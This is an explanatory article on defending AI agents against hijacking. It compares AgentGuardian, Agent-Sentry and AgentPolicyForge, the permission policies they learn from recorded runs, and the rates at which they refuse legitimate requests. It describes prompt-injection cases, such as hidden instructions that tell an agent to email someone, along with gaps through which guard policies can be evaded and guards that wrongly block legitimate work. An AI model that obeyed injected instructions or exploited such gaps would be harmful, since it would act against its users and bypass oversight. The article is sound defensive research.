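Limiting an AI agent's tool calls can reduce the harm an attacker does by hijacking the agent. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's permissions from recordings of legitimate use. The resulting policy has three parts: the order in which the agent may call its tools, patterns that each tool's inputs must match, and ranges for values such as the time of day and text length.

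The policy was tested on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary and another that diagnoses computer problems. For each application, 60 legitimate runs were recorded, and then 40 other legitimate requests and 10 violations were tried. The policy wrongly refused 8 of the 80 legitimate test requests and missed 2 of the 20 violations. Half of the wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved sequences of steps that weren't in the recordings.

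The policy also stopped six more legitimate requests because the language model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because stopping the agent was correct, but a user would still have seen 14 of 80 requests fail.

Many of the violations were easy to spot. Abaev and colleagues list examples such as malformed email addresses and requests to run system commands in the middle of a complaint about a slow computer. We can therefore infer little from the result about a careful attacker.

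The input patterns don't always follow the subset principle. With only 10 recorded runs, the patterns for writing files accepted almost any text, and they became narrower with 60. The narrowest hypothesis can only get broader as examples are added, so the early patterns must have been much too broad. A language model writes the final patterns, and nothing requires them to be narrow. Abaev and colleagues give an example meant to limit an agent to certain text files in two folders. Its last alternative accepts any file path without spaces, so the agent can read text files in every other folder.

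*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) records where each piece of information in a tool call came from, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and harmful in another. In one example, some users ask the agent to email a woman called Lily. In another task, the user wants to delete a calendar event, but hidden instructions tell the agent to email her. A list of approved addresses must either include Lily and let the attack through or leave her out and block legitimate email. Agent-Sentry can detect whether her address came from the user or from text the agent had read.

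Agent-Sentry learns from recorded attacks as well as legitimate runs, so its results don't measure what positive examples can do alone. But unlike AgentGuardian's developers, Sequeira and Iqbal tested it on a second set of tasks that it hadn't learned from. They tried its first check both as a statistical classifier and as a set of rules.

| System | Legitimate runs refused, similar tasks | Legitimate runs refused, different set of tasks |
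|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian | 10% | not tested |
| Agent-Sentry, classifier | 3.6% | 35.6% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules | 10.7% | 20.9% |

The classifier refused about ten times as many legitimate runs on the second set. Those tasks combined tools in new ways, and their instructions were vaguer. A user might say "read the file and pay the bill" without giving an account number, so the number had to come from the file, as it would in an attack. Both versions still blocked more than 90 percent of attacks. The paper's abstract gives a lower refusal rate, 4.9 percent, for tasks from the second set, but that figure comes from testing the rules on the same runs used to build them.

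Developers can also create negative examples by letting an agent break rules where it can do no harm. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) run tool calls in test environments, record which ones violate a written policy, and train a guard on both the violations and the compliant calls. In every violation, the agent uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of permitted tools would catch none of them. Compared with stating the policy in the agent's instructions, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 40 to 44 percent and refused fewer legitimate requests.

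### Rare actions and recorded misuse

A rare but legitimate action may not occur during the recording period. An action that occurs at random about once a month has a 95 percent chance of appearing in a 90-day log. For one that occurs about once a year, the chance is only 22 percent. Some rare actions are also urgent, such as restoring files from a backup after a disk fails, so refusing them is especially harmful.

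Some common actions never appear in the log. For example, AWS's logs don't record when someone passes a role to a service, which means giving the service a set of permissions to work with. The generated policy therefore leaves out permission to do this, even if somebody does it every day. A longer recording won't fix this, so the administrator has to know about the gap.

Rules that limit a value to its observed range regularly block a small share of legitimate actions. One of AgentGuardian's rules lets an agent read files only between 7:33 a.m. and 8:25 p.m., the earliest and latest times in the recordings. If each of the 60 runs had provided one independent time, the next run would fall outside the range with probability 2/61, about 3 percent. Each additional range adds more refusals.

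The opposite danger is that the recording already contains misuse. In learning mode, AppArmor lets an intruder's actions succeed and logs them, and in the log they look like access the program needs. AWS's tool also considers requests that the old policy refused, so an administrator should check that the draft doesn't grant them. Later legitimate activity won't remove the mistake, as with a single mislabeled example on the dial.

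Abaev and colleagues assume that the recordings are clean, but suggest leaving out inputs that occur too rarely or having staff review them. A minimum frequency would remove an attack that occurred only once, but it would also remove the yearly backup test, and an intruder who repeated an action often enough would still get it into the policy. Jamrozik relies on the reviewer. The sandbox will block any function that a malicious app hides during testing, and any function the app uses during testing appears in a list that a person can read. The review works only if somebody reads the list and recognizes the problem.

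### Users who approve everything

Asking the user about each exception can accommodate rare actions, but the policy doesn't protect a user who always says yes. Users are likely to do this. In a survey of 308 Android users that Jamrozik cites, only 17 percent had paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3 percent could answer three questions about them correctly.

Jamrozik's remedy is to ask users rarely and specifically. A request to send a text message right after the user has tapped "buy" is easier to judge than a request for access to all text messages. This is plausible but untested, because the 18 scripted tasks measured only how often users would be asked, not how they would answer. Each question gives users more information under the narrower policy, but there were also four times as many questions, which could teach people to stop reading them.

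Agent-Sentry sends unclear cases, about 3 percent of decisions when the classifier makes the first check, to a language model instead of the user. This avoids tiring the user with questions, but the model's judgment depends heavily on its instructions. When Sequeira and Iqbal used the model alone to judge every action, it allowed 98 percent of legitimate runs and blocked 95 percent of attacks. With simpler, unrefined instructions, the same model allowed 82 percent and blocked 76 percent. They warn that it won't reliably stop an attacker who sends a realistic invoice with the wrong account number.
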